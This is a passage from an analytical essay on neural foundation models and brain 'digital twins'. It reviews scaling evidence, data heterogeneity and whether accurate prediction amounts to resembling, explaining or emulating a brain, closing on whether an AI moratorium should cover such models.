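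Real neurons are less interchangeable than those in the example, which is deliberately symmetrical. NuCLR can assign neurons in new mice to brain regions from their activity alone, so recordings from other brains can narrow down what an unfamiliar neuron does. How much they do so has to be measured.

### What 2,000 hours of recordings bought

Ye and colleagues measured this with NDT3, the successor to NDT2. They gathered about 1,750 hours of recordings, which they round to 2,000, from more than 30 monkeys and six people. Most came from electrodes in motor cortex, paired with measured movements, muscle activity or forces. Many of the people could not move, so their recordings were paired with the movements experimenters asked them to attempt or imagine. One NDT3 token holds the spike counts of up to 32 electrode channels over 20 milliseconds, so the dataset's billion tokens correspond to roughly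 30 billion neural tokens, about a fifth of OmniMouse's.

The team trained networks with 45 million and 350 million parameters on 1.5 hours or more of this data. The largest run took 20,000 GPU-hours. They then fine-tuned the networks on eight decoding tasks. In four of these, monkeys steadied an unstable cursor, moved their fingers, reached for random targets, or reached and grasped while sensors recorded their muscle activity. In the other four, people with implants tried to grip with a given force, move and click a cursor, steer two cursors at once, or reach and grasp with an arm.

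Pretraining helped on average, mostly when target data were scarce. Once there were about 1.5 hours of target recordings, pretrained networks did no better than networks trained from scratch. Both kept improving with more target data, so there was still more to learn from the recordings. A benefit limited to the first hour and a half is still valuable to a patient who finds calibration exhausting.

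Other studies fit this pattern. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) found that pretrained models predicted responses to stimulation better than single-session models after 1,000 to 2,500 calibration trials. By 5,000 trials, the two performed equally well. In *NeuroLens* (2026), pretraining on 39 earlier sessions raised R² for decoding movement by an average of 0.076 on five new sessions, but the models were trained on only a fifth of each new session, and the gap might have closed with more data.

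More pretraining data also helped only modestly. Averaged over 31 combinations of task and amount of target data, the 45M version of NDT3 improved as pretraining grew from 1.5 to 200 hours, but not beyond that. The 350M version trained on 2,000 hours did best, but its lead over the 350M version trained on 200 hours was not statistically significant. Even that small lead may not come entirely from other brains, because the 2,000-hour pretraining data included at least some of the human test participants. Ye and colleagues excluded all of them from the smaller pretraining datasets, and excluded the test monkeys from every dataset.

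In one experiment, the team gave each model the same 1.5 hours of recordings from the monkey it would be tested on. Adding 200 hours from more than ten other monkeys didn't improve the results, while adding 200 hours from the same monkey, recorded in other experiments, helped slightly. With the full 2,000 hours, the 45M network got worse, probably because the dissimilar recordings interfered with learning. The 350M network didn't get worse. So a larger network can help with varied data even when it isn't much more accurate on any single animal.

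### Scrambled channels and unfamiliar directions

Ye and colleagues doubt that enlarging such transformers will be enough. One of their two reasons is sensor variability, meaning that a given input channel corresponds to different cells in different recordings.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned NDT3 on one minute from a target session plus other recordings of the same behaviour. Other sessions from the same monkey helped a good deal, even after pretraining. Sessions from a different monkey helped only networks without pretraining. Ye and colleagues think the pretrained network had already learned whatever it could from another monkey's recordings.

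The team then reordered the target session's channels so that they no longer lined up with the same monkey's other sessions. Those sessions then helped about as little as another animal's. Shifting the channels by only 16 positions, half a token, had the same effect. When the team kept each group of 32 channels intact and shuffled only the groups, some of the benefit returned. The network had evidently relied on each position in a token corresponding to the same electrode. This is partly a weakness of NDT3's design, so feeding in the channels differently might improve transfer between animals.

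Their other reason is that the behaviour in these experiments is stereotyped, mostly short, repeated reaches and grasps. In one test a monkey pushed in one of eight directions, and the team fine-tuned NDT3 on three of them. A simple linear decoder, built on a two-dimensional summary of the neural activity, predicted roughly the right direction for the other five. NDT3's predictions stayed close to the three directions used in fine-tuning, and pretraining helped only a little, for directions that lay between those three. The network had not learned from thousands of recorded reaches that reaching directions form a circle, or at least not in a form it could apply to a new monkey.

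The gains from pretraining did persist through smaller changes, such as when the recording was an hour older, when the monkey's arm started from a different position, and when a spring resisted its fingers. NDT3 also improved decoding from brain areas that handle touch and eye movements. However, Ye and colleagues warn that the networks may have learned features of how experiments are run, such as regular trial lengths, rather than something about brains. In a poster, *Neural Data Transformer 3*, they say that more scaling may improve some tasks if the models also grow.

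### Five well-chosen sessions against 84

If recordings differ so much in usefulness, choosing among them might be better than pooling them all. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Heterogeneity Limits the Scaling Effect of Pretraining Neural Data Transformers*, using two International Brain Laboratory collections in which mice performed the same task. In the Repeated Site collection, every laboratory aimed its probe at the same brain regions, while the Brainwide Map covered as many regions as possible. The team pretrained transformers with stitching on 20 to 84 sessions of the first collection and 20 to 200 of the second, then fine-tuned them on held-out sessions.

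Using more than 20 sessions brought little improvement. The largest gain was 4.2 percent, in predicting neurons' activity from that of others in the same region, and it took more than four times as many Repeated Site sessions. The Brainwide Map gave smaller gains on every task that involved particular neurons or regions. Forecasting improved in both collections but levelled off at around 80 sessions, and decoding the mouse's choice showed no clear trend.

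Jiang and colleagues conclude that mismatched brain regions limit scaling, but their evidence is mixed. The fuller results in Jiang's dissertation, *Inferring Spatiotemporal Structure through Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), show that the best pretrained models beat single-session models by a larger percentage on the Brainwide Map than on the Repeated Site data, on all five measures. For instance, pretraining improved predictions of one region from the others by 6.0 percent on the Brainwide Map and 4.6 percent on the Repeated Site data. Variety in the data therefore reduced how much additional sessions helped, but not the overall benefit of pretraining. The team also lacked the computing power to try larger networks on the Brainwide Map, and NDT3's results suggest that varied data require a larger network.

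Their experiment on choosing sessions is more persuasive. They trained a separate transformer on each of the 84 Repeated Site sessions, froze it, and fitted only new input and output matrices to a target session. They ranked the 84 sessions by how well these frozen networks forecast the target's activity. Then they pretrained new models on top-ranked, bottom-ranked, or randomly chosen sessions. The table gives the best improvement over a model trained on the target session alone, averaged over five targets.

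| Sessions used for pretraining | Improvement in forecasting |
|---|---|
| Five top-ranked sessions | 12.0% |
| Up to 40, from the top of the ranking | 14.0% |
| Up to 40, at random | 9.5% |
| Up to 40, from the bottom of the ranking | 5.4% |

Five chosen sessions beat both the best random set and all 84 sessions together. The margin varied from more than five percentage points for one target to almost nothing for another. The useful sessions also differed between targets, and no session was in the top five for all of them.

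This makes it harder to interpret a claim that a model "improves with more data". A larger random set of sessions is more likely to include one of the few that matter. Five sessions drawn from 84 have a 27 percent chance of including at least one of a target's top five, while 40 sessions have a 96 percent chance. Part of the improvement seen with more data may come from this higher chance. The order in which sessions are added also changes the slope of the curve, since a model that starts with the best sessions has little left to gain. Jiang and colleagues think that earlier claims of scaling may be premature, because most of those studies compared single sessions with a full dataset and tested few sizes in between. *Not All Sessions Are Equal*, a follow-up on choosing sessions, makes the milder claim that the benefits may need to be re-examined.

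The result has several limitations. The ranking requires data from the target session and 84 separately trained networks, each of which takes about an hour to train on one graphics processor. The experiment covered one task, and the shared network had only 12 million parameters, which stayed frozen during fine-tuning. A larger network, fine-tuned in full, might have made better use of all 84 sessions. Jiang appears to be still pursuing the approach as co-founder of Mindmorphic, which builds foundation models for neural recordings.

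Several studies that compared more than two dataset sizes did find steady gains. *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025) pretrained models on 20, 49 and 75 sessions from three monkeys, and on a larger collection, and their advantage over single-session models grew with the number of sessions. *BaRISTA* (2025) reports that classification of recordings from electrodes inside human brains improved as the share of available data used for pretraining rose from 5 to 75 percent.

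Differences in how similar the brains are may explain why the results disagree. *POCO*, the forecasting study, found that adding more sessions from the same dataset helped but adding data from other species did not. It also simulated groups of brains and varied how alike their wiring was. It proposes that pooling recordings helps significantly only when the individuals are similar enough.

### Training on regular neurons first

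Neurons within one recording also differ, and some may be better to train on than others. *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining* (Bae, Richards and colleagues, 2025) presents the best evidence that a model can improve with size despite such differences. Its method, POYO-CAP, pretrains a model on neurons with regular activity, then fine-tunes it on the erratic ones.

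The study used calcium imaging from the Allen Institute, which covers 13 lines of mice, each engineered so that a particular class of neuron glows. It calculated the skewness and kurtosis of the activity in each line. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of it lies in rare extremes, so a cell that is silent except for occasional bursts scores high on both. Four lines fell below the cut-off. Three contain inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, and the fourth contains neurons that send signals from the cortex to the thalamus. The network pretrained on these four lines by predicting the hidden second half of each stretch of activity and identifying the angle of striped patterns the mice were watching.

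After fine-tuning on the other nine lines, POYO-CAP reconstructed film frames with a structural similarity of 0.593, where 1 means identical images, and identified the direction of moving stripes 55.5 percent of the time. The same design trained from scratch on all the neurons scored 0.528 and 49.2 percent, so POYO-CAP's relative gains were 12 to 13 percent. Reconstruction improved steadily as the network grew, about 40 percent more steeply than without pretraining. When Bae and colleagues added erratic neurons to the pretraining data, small networks did well but larger ones were barely better.

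The choice of neurons mattered. Pretraining on a random set of neurons of the same size worked less well than pretraining on the regular ones, scoring 0.532 on the film task, and pretraining on the erratic neurons was worse than no pretraining. The labels also mattered. When pretraining left out the task of naming angles, accuracy on the stripes fell to 9.9 percent and the film score fell to 0.496, below that of the network trained from scratch. Much of the gain on stripes therefore came from training on a nearly identical task with other mice.

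The film result is also limited because the training and test frames came from the same film, so a network can do well by recognising familiar frames without learning to reconstruct new ones. POYO-CAP supports Jiang and colleagues' view that the choice of data is important, but it counts against the more pessimistic reading of their work. It suggests that a plateau can come from a poor mixture of recordings, and that a better mixture may raise it.

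### Parameters that grow with every recorded neuron

Most neural foundation models keep separate parameters for each neuron, which becomes a burden as recordings include more neurons. A language model can learn a word's meaning from millions of documents, but a neuron's parameters can be learned only from recordings of that neuron, so each added neuron requires more parameters and its own data to fit them.

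In Jiang and colleagues' models, the matrices for one session contain about 1.2 million parameters on average. Across 84 sessions, they total about 100 million, more than eight times the size of the shared network. OmniMouse has 779 million specific parameters, or about 340 for each neuron in its dataset. At that rate, a model of all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would need about 24 billion parameters, excluding any shared network. A model of a human brain, which has about a thousand times as many neurons, would need about 24 trillion.

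These parameters require less computing than their number suggests, because the network looks up only the ones for the neurons it is processing. They still take up memory, and each needs enough data to fit it. They also complicate scaling curves. Jiang points out that developers of language models can measure error directly on unseen text. Most neural models need calibration first, so their scaling curves reflect both pretraining and calibration.

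NDT3 uses the same input weights for every group of 32 channels, so the number of input weights doesn't grow as channels are added. However, this makes the model sensitive to the order of the channels. NuCLR avoids both problems, but it only identifies neurons.

### What planned recordings could change

The largest new effort is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced on 2 November 2026. It aims to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and train a foundation model on them. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, are funding the project, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford would not disclose the sum.

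The plan allows about 140 hours per person, which suits the evidence on heterogeneity, since NDT3 gained more from extra data on the same monkey than from data on other monkeys. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) also includes a step to determine scaling curves, and commitments to compare the model with simpler baselines and share the data with other researchers. Each of its ten campaigns will add a new kind of mental activity. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced, which is far more varied than reaching for a target.

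But the project uses functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen at a scale of about a millimetre, and magnetoencephalography, which picks up magnetic fields outside the head with millisecond timing, rather than recording single neurons. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. Averaging over so many makes different people easier to compare, since everyone has a visual cortex in roughly the same place, but it discards what distinguishes one cell from its neighbour. The institute hopes that a model required to match both kinds of recording, along with behaviour, will predict activity at a finer resolution than either, rivalling invasive recordings. This is a hypothesis, and the finer detail is difficult to recover because many different patterns of firing can produce the same average. Testing it would require recordings from inside the brain.

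Meta also works mostly with recordings from outside the head. Its TRIBE model predicts brain scans. Jiang cites a 2025 study by Banville and colleagues at Meta, in which decoding images from functional MRI scaled better than the models of spikes did. The Enigma Project, a separate Stanford effort, builds foundation models from large recordings of individual neurons in animals, so it is more directly relevant to the shortage that limits OmniMouse.

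Brain implants could add long recordings from individual users. Jiang names Neuralink among the companies accelerating human trials, and Ye and colleagues expect academic and industrial implant work to increase recordings from hundreds of subject-hours to thousands. Someone who used an implant for eight hours a day would generate about 2,900 hours in a year, more than the whole NDT3 dataset. But those hours would come from a small patch of one brain. Judging by the NDT3 results, they would improve that user's decoder much more than anyone else's, and other researchers could use them only if the company stored and shared them.

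### Why recordings accumulate more slowly than text

Developers of language models could copy most of their text from what people had already written for other reasons. An hour of neural recording takes at least an hour of an animal's or a person's time. Recording single neurons also takes surgery, ethical approval, expensive equipment and trained staff. Few people have implants, and those who do must consent. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* lists five monkey datasets, which other decoding studies also use. The datasets contain one to three animals each and 167 sessions in total.

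The variety of recordings is even harder to increase than their volume, because scientists usually restrict what an animal does to test a particular hypothesis. Combining recordings from laboratories that run different experiments adds variety, but a model then also has to handle different cells, sensors and file formats.

Datasets can still grow. One with ten times as many sessions as OmniMouse's would have 3,230, which ten microscopes could record in about 15 months if each completed one session every working day. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about 13 years, unless laboratories bought more microscopes or each session captured far more of the brain.

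## Whether accurate prediction shows how a brain works

Larger and more varied datasets would probably make neural foundation models more accurate. That would make them better instruments, but it might not bring them closer to emulations, because an emulation has to produce the same outputs as the brain in the same way the brain does.

Someone who says that a digital twin "captures" mouse visual cortex could be making any of three claims. The first, about prediction, is that the twin outputs roughly the activity that the mouse's neurons would produce in response to a new video. The second, about resemblance, is that the twin computes this output in steps like the mouse's, so that one stage of the network does what the retina does and another does what the cortex does. The third, about explanation, is that the twin helps people understand why the neurons respond as they do, in terms that also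 apply to cases nobody has recorded.

There is good evidence that the models predict neural activity accurately, at least for grey-scale videos and a mouse on a treadmill. Separate evidence is needed to show that they resemble the brain or explain how it works, and a model can do either without the other. A perfect copy of a mouse's brain would be just as hard to understand as the original. A textbook diagram of the retina can explain a good deal while predicting hardly anything. Whole brain emulation requires prediction and resemblance but not, strictly, explanation, although it's hard to see how anyone would build an emulation without understanding a lot about brains.

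### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a neuron fires once when a spot of light moves from left to right across its patch of the visual field and stays silent when the spot moves from right to left. It receives signals from two light detectors, L on the left and R on the right.

In model A, the neuron fires only when a delayed signal from L arrives together with a direct signal from R. A spot moving right passes L first, and the delay makes up for the travel time, so the signals arrive together. If the spot moves left, it passes R first, and the delayed signal from L arrives too late.

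In model B, L excites the neuron directly, while R sends a delayed signal that blocks L's. A spot moving right reaches L first, so the neuron fires before R can block it. A spot moving left reaches R first, so R's delayed signal arrives in time to cancel the signal from L.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spot moves right | 1 spike | 1 spike |
| Spot moves left | 0 | 0 |
| Spot flashes at L only | 0 | 1 spike |
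| Spot moves left after a drug has disabled the block | 0 | 1 spike |

The two models are equally accurate on recordings of moving spots, and more recordings of this kind wouldn't distinguish them. Model B fires slightly earlier, but a microscope that images each cell only a few times a second would probably miss the difference. Vision scientists have proposed both mechanisms for real motion detectors. If the real neuron works like model B, model A predicts every recorded response correctly but predicts the drug's effect incorrectly.

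The flash at L is enough to tell the models apart without any drug, so testing more varied stimuli can sometimes show which model is right. Researchers can also search for stimuli on which models disagree, a strategy that the computational neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). But this only helps them choose among models that already exist, and some differences may appear only when an experimenter interferes with the tissue.

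*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* describes a real pair of twins with this kind of mismatch. The team trained eight twins on the same V1 recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. All eight had the same recurrent stage and the same kind of readout, but each used a different network to process the images. The team then froze the twins and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a stimulus from a twin's internal activity.

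Two of the twins predicted the neurons' activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. Probes for detecting a faint target also did about equally well on both, scoring 0.908 and 0.906. But probes for identifying which of eight angles a striped pattern had were right 78 percent of the time with one twin and 61 percent with the other, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The gap between the twins is larger than the variation between repeated training runs. It is a milder difference than the one between models A and B, because a probe shows which information is easy to extract from a network, and the network may not use it in its predictions.

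Across all eight twins, however, better prediction tended to go with better probe scores. The correlation was 0.88 for detecting targets and 0.79 for angles. For the direction of moving dots it was 0.69, not quite statistically significant, and probes of most of the twins did little better than guessing on that task. Accurate prediction is therefore some evidence about a model's internal steps, even though it doesn't determine them.

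The same study compared the twins with what physiologists know about mouse V1. Individual units preferred stripes of about the right width and were moderately selective for their angle, as real V1 neurons are. The population as a whole matched less well. The team split the hidden activity into independent patterns and ranked them by how much of the variation each accounts for. In mouse V1, the share falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the pattern's rank, so the 200th pattern accounts for about a tenth as much as the 20th. In the twins it fell faster, so a few dominant patterns accounted for more of the activity than they do in a mouse. The most accurate twins came closest to the mouse, with a correlation of −0.81 between accuracy and the steepness of the fall.

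This is thin evidence that improving accuracy will by itself make the internal activity more brain-like, since all eight twins belong to one family. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* also cites a contrary result from a 2025 study by Liscai and colleagues, which examined the activity that twins predict rather than their hidden activity. The study found that a twin can predict single neurons well while getting the geometry of the whole population wrong. Correcting the geometry made the predictions less accurate, so a developer who cares only about the prediction score would have no reason to do it.

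### Inside the mouse twin

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined the twin released by Wang and colleagues as a physiologist would examine an animal. They ran 88 sequences of drifting stripes, dots and lines through the network and sampled 2,000 artificial units at each stage. They then compared the units' responses with published recordings from the retina and V1 of mice shown the same kinds of pattern.

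Bertram and colleagues made the comparison in three ways. They checked how well the activity at each stage distinguished between the patterns. They arranged the units by which patterns they responded to and when, to see whether the population had the same overall organisation as in a mouse. They also traced how the whole population's activity changed from moment to moment while a pattern was moving.

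The recurrent stage, the part of the twin's core that has a memory, was the most like V1. Its activity separated the patterns into clear groups, with some overlap between similar dot patterns, as in the mouse. Its responses to each type of pattern also followed similar paths over time, in bundles about as tight as those in V1. The twin's final output resembled V1 in a different way, with units that formed a continuum from one type of response to the next.

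The early convolutional layers looked much less like a retina. They contained a group of units that responded strongly to every pattern, and the retina has no such cells. *Manifolds and Modules*, a workshop paper the same team presented in December 2025, traces this group to the borders of the network's feature maps, where the software fills in artificial values so that its filters can reach the edge. When the team sampled only the central units, the group disappeared. The team kept the group in its main analysis because the artefact is present whenever the twin runs.

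Later parts of the network also failed to match the brain. The readout units fell into separate clusters. Nearly every cluster came from a single learned feature, and the units within it behaved almost identically. Real cells of one type vary more, even in the retina. Many of the output units responded only briefly, unlike the V1 recordings. The paths of the twin's activity also crossed less often than the mouse's. Noise in the recordings could produce extra crossings, but Bertram and colleagues doubt that noise explains all of them, because the crossings appear mainly late in the response and noise should have disturbed the early part too.

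The workshop paper measures what each stage adds by having a classifier name the pattern. The classifier was right 62 percent of the time using an early layer, 88 percent using the readout, and 77 percent using the final output. The recurrent stage gave the highest accuracy. The team infers that this stage does most of the useful visual processing and that later stages mainly fit the recordings.

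Bertram and colleagues also averaged four standard measures of similarity between each stage and each part of the mouse's visual system. Higher scores mean a closer match.

| Stage of the twin | Match with retina | Match with V1 |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Eighth convolutional layer | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Recurrent stage | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Final output | 0.34 | 0.48 |

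The twin's recurrent stage is the closest match to both the retina and V1. If the twin processed images in the same order as a mouse, its early layers should match the retina better than its later stages do.

I would put moderate weight on these numbers.

 

A score of 0.53 is hard to judge without knowing what two mice would score against each other. Researchers also dispute how reliable such measures are. One of the four measures gave the first layer a high similarity score with the mouse for an irrelevant reason, which is that repeating stripes make the layer's activity go round in loops. Wang and colleagues didn't design the early layers to represent a retina, so the mismatch there doesn't contradict anything they claimed. Both papers come from one team and concern one network, so they amount to a single piece of evidence.

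That evidence still counts against strong claims of resemblance. Bertram and colleagues call the network only a "partial digital twin", and the workshop paper suggests that neural foundation models may work more like other foundation models than like brains. This gives some support to people who regard them as ordinary learning systems, although it concerns how the network processes stripes and dots and is only weak evidence of what else it could learn. The team proposes adding recurrence to the early layers and reducing the number of features in the readout. Aran Nayebi, a researcher who builds brain-inspired AI, goes further in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 209 Aran Nayebi*, suggesting that the Turing test be updated for this field so that a model also has to match the brain's internal representations.

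### The debate over explanation

Neuroscientists disagree about how much these models will explain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on models that improve as they train on more brain data. The article covers an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, published in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026. They debate whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

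Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, make a detailed case for caution. Their historical example is Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which predicted the planets' positions accurately although it was false. Their modern example is a set of networks that other researchers trained on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws exactly. The networks predicted the orbits well but failed on related physics problems, so they had apparently not learned the laws. If a network can miss a simple law that fully determines its training data, there is little reason to assume that a network trained on neural activity will find the much messier mechanisms of the cortex.

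Serre and Pavlick also discuss Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. In some cases, Centaur remains accurate when researchers remove the information about the task, because it can exploit regularities in the sequence of choices. A person couldn't do the task that way. Serre and Pavlick accept that the mouse twin's weights partly reflect cell types and connections, but point out that this doesn't reveal the circuits the cortex uses to compute. They warn that neuroscientists could replace one black box with another of comparable complexity.

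Another essay, The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, describes what an explanation would add. It argues that Newton's theory was barely more accurate than older predictions but covered orbits, falling apples and tides with a single law. Its example from neuroscience is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles. That discovery led to a general idea of how sensory systems build complex features from simple ones, which inspired convolutional networks. The mouse twin's core is convolutional, so its accuracy depends partly on an earlier explanation.

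The case for relying on prediction starts from the brain's complexity. The Transmitter's *Accepting "the bitter lesson" and embracing the brain's complexity* argues that neural activity depends so much on context that neuroscientists must train large models on vast amounts of data to gain insight into it. (The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge.) Neural activity may have no equivalent of Newton's laws. But Juan Gallego, who is broadly hopeful about these models, worries in The Transmitter that models with so many parameters may never yield the compact ideas that people recognise as understanding.

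A trained network is also much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can measure every unit, repeat an experiment exactly, and remove any part to see what changes. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that AI systems, though not built to explain the brain, can help to do so if scientists treat them as organisms to perturb and evolve. For example, a predictive model suggested the two-part receptive fields that Ding, Tran and colleagues found in V1, and experiments in mice confirmed them. This explanation is modest and simple, and it holds whether or not the model's internal steps resemble those in the mouse's brain.

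Serre and Pavlick accept much of this. They think studying a network's mechanisms can produce useful hypotheses even if the brain's mechanisms turn out to be different. In language models, for instance, researchers can add one list of numbers to the internal activity for "good" to get "bad", and another to get the Spanish "bueno". If human concepts have a similar structure, the same arithmetic should work on recorded brain activity, which experimenters can test.

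The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether scale alone will make models converge on the brain's mechanisms. Serre and Pavlick doubt it, because evolution and development shaped brains under constraints that artificial networks don't share. The eight V1 twins are weak evidence for convergence, and the mismatches inside Wang and colleagues' twin are weak evidence against it. For now, researchers can draw a possible explanation from a predictive model, but they need experiments on animals to establish it.

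### A model without a body

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body inevitably shapes how the brain works, because the two evolved together, and that neuroscientists often neglect this when they study one brain system at a time. By this reasoning, a digital twin that models isolated neurons leaves out what the neurons are for.

A mouse uses vision to act, and its actions change what it sees next. When it turns its head, the image sweeps across its retina, and its brain has to distinguish this from movement in the world. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the mouse's behavior doesn't affect the video, and the twin receives eye movements and running as inputs rather than producing them. The twin can learn that running goes with stronger responses without containing anything that decides to run or that would benefit from seeing better while running.

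Researchers can address part of this objection by changing their experiments. The recordings in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* already come from freely moving mice. Mineault and colleagues include virtual bodies in their plan for simulating brains, so a researcher can be optimistic about data-driven models and still think the body matters. But a network trained only to predict recordings of a moving animal doesn't have to control the animal's movements. If its outputs steered a simulated mouse, small errors would change what the mouse saw next, and the network would soon face situations that no recording contains.

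The objection has little force against claims to predict, because a decoder can drive a prosthetic arm without any account of why the patient's neurons evolved. It is stronger against claims to explain the brain and strongest against claims to emulate it. An emulation must behave as the original would, so it needs something to sense and something to move.

### What separates a twin from an emulation

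Even with a simulated body, a digital twin would lack several things that an emulation needs, including the ability to learn. A mouse's synapses change with experience, so its neurons may respond differently to a striped pattern after the pattern has come to signal food. The twin's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its recurrent stage retains information about recent frames, but nothing in it corresponds to a lasting change in a synapse. Researchers could refit the twin to new recordings, but that would only copy the result of the mouse's learning.

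The twin also doesn't model brain chemistry directly. Substances such as noradrenaline and acetylcholine alter how whole populations of neurons respond, over periods ranging from less than a second to hours. The twin gets information about the animal's state only from running speed and pupil size, which can't distinguish every chemical state that affects the cortex. It has no parameter for a receptor or an ion channel, so it can't predict the effect of a drug the recorded mice never received.

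Most of the brain is also missing from the recordings. The OmniMouse data cover about 32,000 neurons per mouse, less than 0.05% of the brain's neurons. Unrecorded neurons can cause a model to misrepresent how the recorded ones affect each other. Suppose recorded neurons A and B are not connected, but an unrecorded neuron C excites both. A model trained only on A and B will learn to predict B accurately from A. If an experimenter then silences A, the model will predict that B falls quiet, but B will keep firing as before. An emulation has to get such cases right, because it is supposed to reproduce the causes of the activity.

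An emulation must also run for a long time without recordings to correct it. OmniMouse forecasts only one second, so to run for an hour it would have to take its own output as input 3,600 times. If each step enlarged an existing error by 5 percent, the error would be about 19 times as large after one minute and about 6,500 times as large after three. Errors can also shrink from step to step, but then the activity may settle into an average that no longer depends on what happened earlier. An emulation only has to stay within the range of activity and behaviour that the brain would show, because a real brain wouldn't repeat itself spike for spike. Wang and colleagues' twin largely avoids the problem because each new video frame helps keep its predictions accurate. Its accuracy is therefore little evidence that it could run without new video.

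The definition of emulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* requires a model to reproduce the brain's causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, which need not be the ion channel. A model with few biophysical assumptions could therefore still be an emulation. For example, a network might qualify without any membrane equations if its units stood for groups of cells and affected one another as the real groups do. The current twins don't meet even this looser standard, because most of the stages between the video and the predicted response don't stand for anything in the tissue.

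### Useful without explaining anything

A defender of the instrument view can accept nearly all of this. Scientists don't expect a microscope to explain cells or work like a cell. Serre and Pavlick themselves compare neural foundation models with AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold doesn't describe the steps by which a protein folds, but it removed a long-standing bottleneck in drug discovery, and its lead developers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Serre and Pavlick think accurate neural models could help adjust brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, find early signs of depression, or improve prosthetics after spinal injuries. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), Pavlick also calls them very promising for analysing brain scans.

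In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reviews a decade of large neuroscience projects and concludes that the effort to build tools has been productive, partly because it identified which capabilities were worth having, even where the method first proposed for them failed. In *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*, Kording (2026) recommends quietism, which in philosophy means declining to take sides on questions that may not need an answer. A laboratory that uses a twin to choose the next day's stimuli can follow that advice, because it can check the twin's predictions against the next day's recordings.

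Microscope users, though, can predict from optical theory roughly where the image will become unreliable. Nobody has a comparable theory for a neural foundation model, so its users have to check it against animals whenever they move to new conditions. How closely its internal steps must match the brain's depends on the question. The match may hardly matter for predicting how a neuron will respond to another video, but it matters a great deal for predicting what happens when a drug disables a synapse or an electrode silences a cell, as models A and B show. Bertram and colleagues likewise say that a twin needs enough internal alignment to support conclusions about mechanisms and interventions.

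The instrument argument for exempting these models from a moratorium therefore depends on what researchers can do with them and how safe they are to build, not on whether they work like brains. An argument that they should be exempt because they are already brain emulations would depend on their resembling brains, which the studies of the mouse twin don't support.

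## Whether these models are general learners

The case for exempting neural foundation models from a moratorium depends partly on whether they are safe to build. Opponents reply that the models are general learning systems that happen to be trained on neural activity. Whether that is true depends on whether "general" describes the training method, the architecture or the finished model.

The training methods are general. Masking works on text, photographs, protein sequences and neural spikes because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the numbers represent. Improvements in one field can therefore carry over to another. For example, the method developed for OmniMouse set a speed record for training a small language model.

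The architectures are mostly general too. Attention can process any data encoded as lists of numbers. POYO's learned latents come from Perceiver IO, a 2021 design for handling text, images and sound with one network. A programmer could change OmniMouse's input and output stages and train its transformer layers on text. This would overwrite what the network had learned about mice and produce a small language model.

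The finished models are not general. A large language model can translate, write code and answer questions about law, and it becomes useful in more fields as developers make it larger. When Willeke and colleagues scaled up OmniMouse, the only gains they measured were better predictions of a mouse's neural activity or behaviour. Researchers can extend such a model to a few other tasks by training a classifier on its internal activity. These classifiers can distinguish the angles of striped patterns and might well recognise handwritten digits, but that would not show that the model could do arithmetic.

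A pause on advanced AI targets finished models with broad abilities. Its supporters fear systems that can plan, deceive people or carry out AI research, and a mouse twin can do none of these, even if its training method is general. A moratorium on every general method or architecture would also stop work on weather forecasting and protein structure. However, a better way to train transformers on brain data may also be a better way to train language models. If a moratorium restricted research on training methods, its enforcers would therefore have a reason to look at what neuroscience laboratories publish. They would have the same reason to look at work from weather forecasting laboratories.

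### Could a good enough model inherit the brain's abilities?

Today's models could still be early versions of something broader. One argument for this is that brains learn generally and a good enough model of a brain does what the brain does, so a good enough neural foundation model would learn generally too. Since more recordings keep improving the models, a moratorium should, on this argument, treat them as future general learners.

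The premise about brains is true of whole animals, to different degrees. A mouse can learn to run a maze, recognize a smell that predicts food or turn a wheel that moves a picture on a screen, but it can't learn algebra. Even a perfect copy of a mouse would therefore worry few supporters of a pause, though a copy of a human would worry more of them. The premise is much less true of the patches of cortex that most recordings cover. Learning from reward depends on signals from elsewhere, such as the dopamine neurons of the midbrain, and learning about places depends heavily on the hippocampus. A perfect model of visual cortex alone would learn much less than the animal does.

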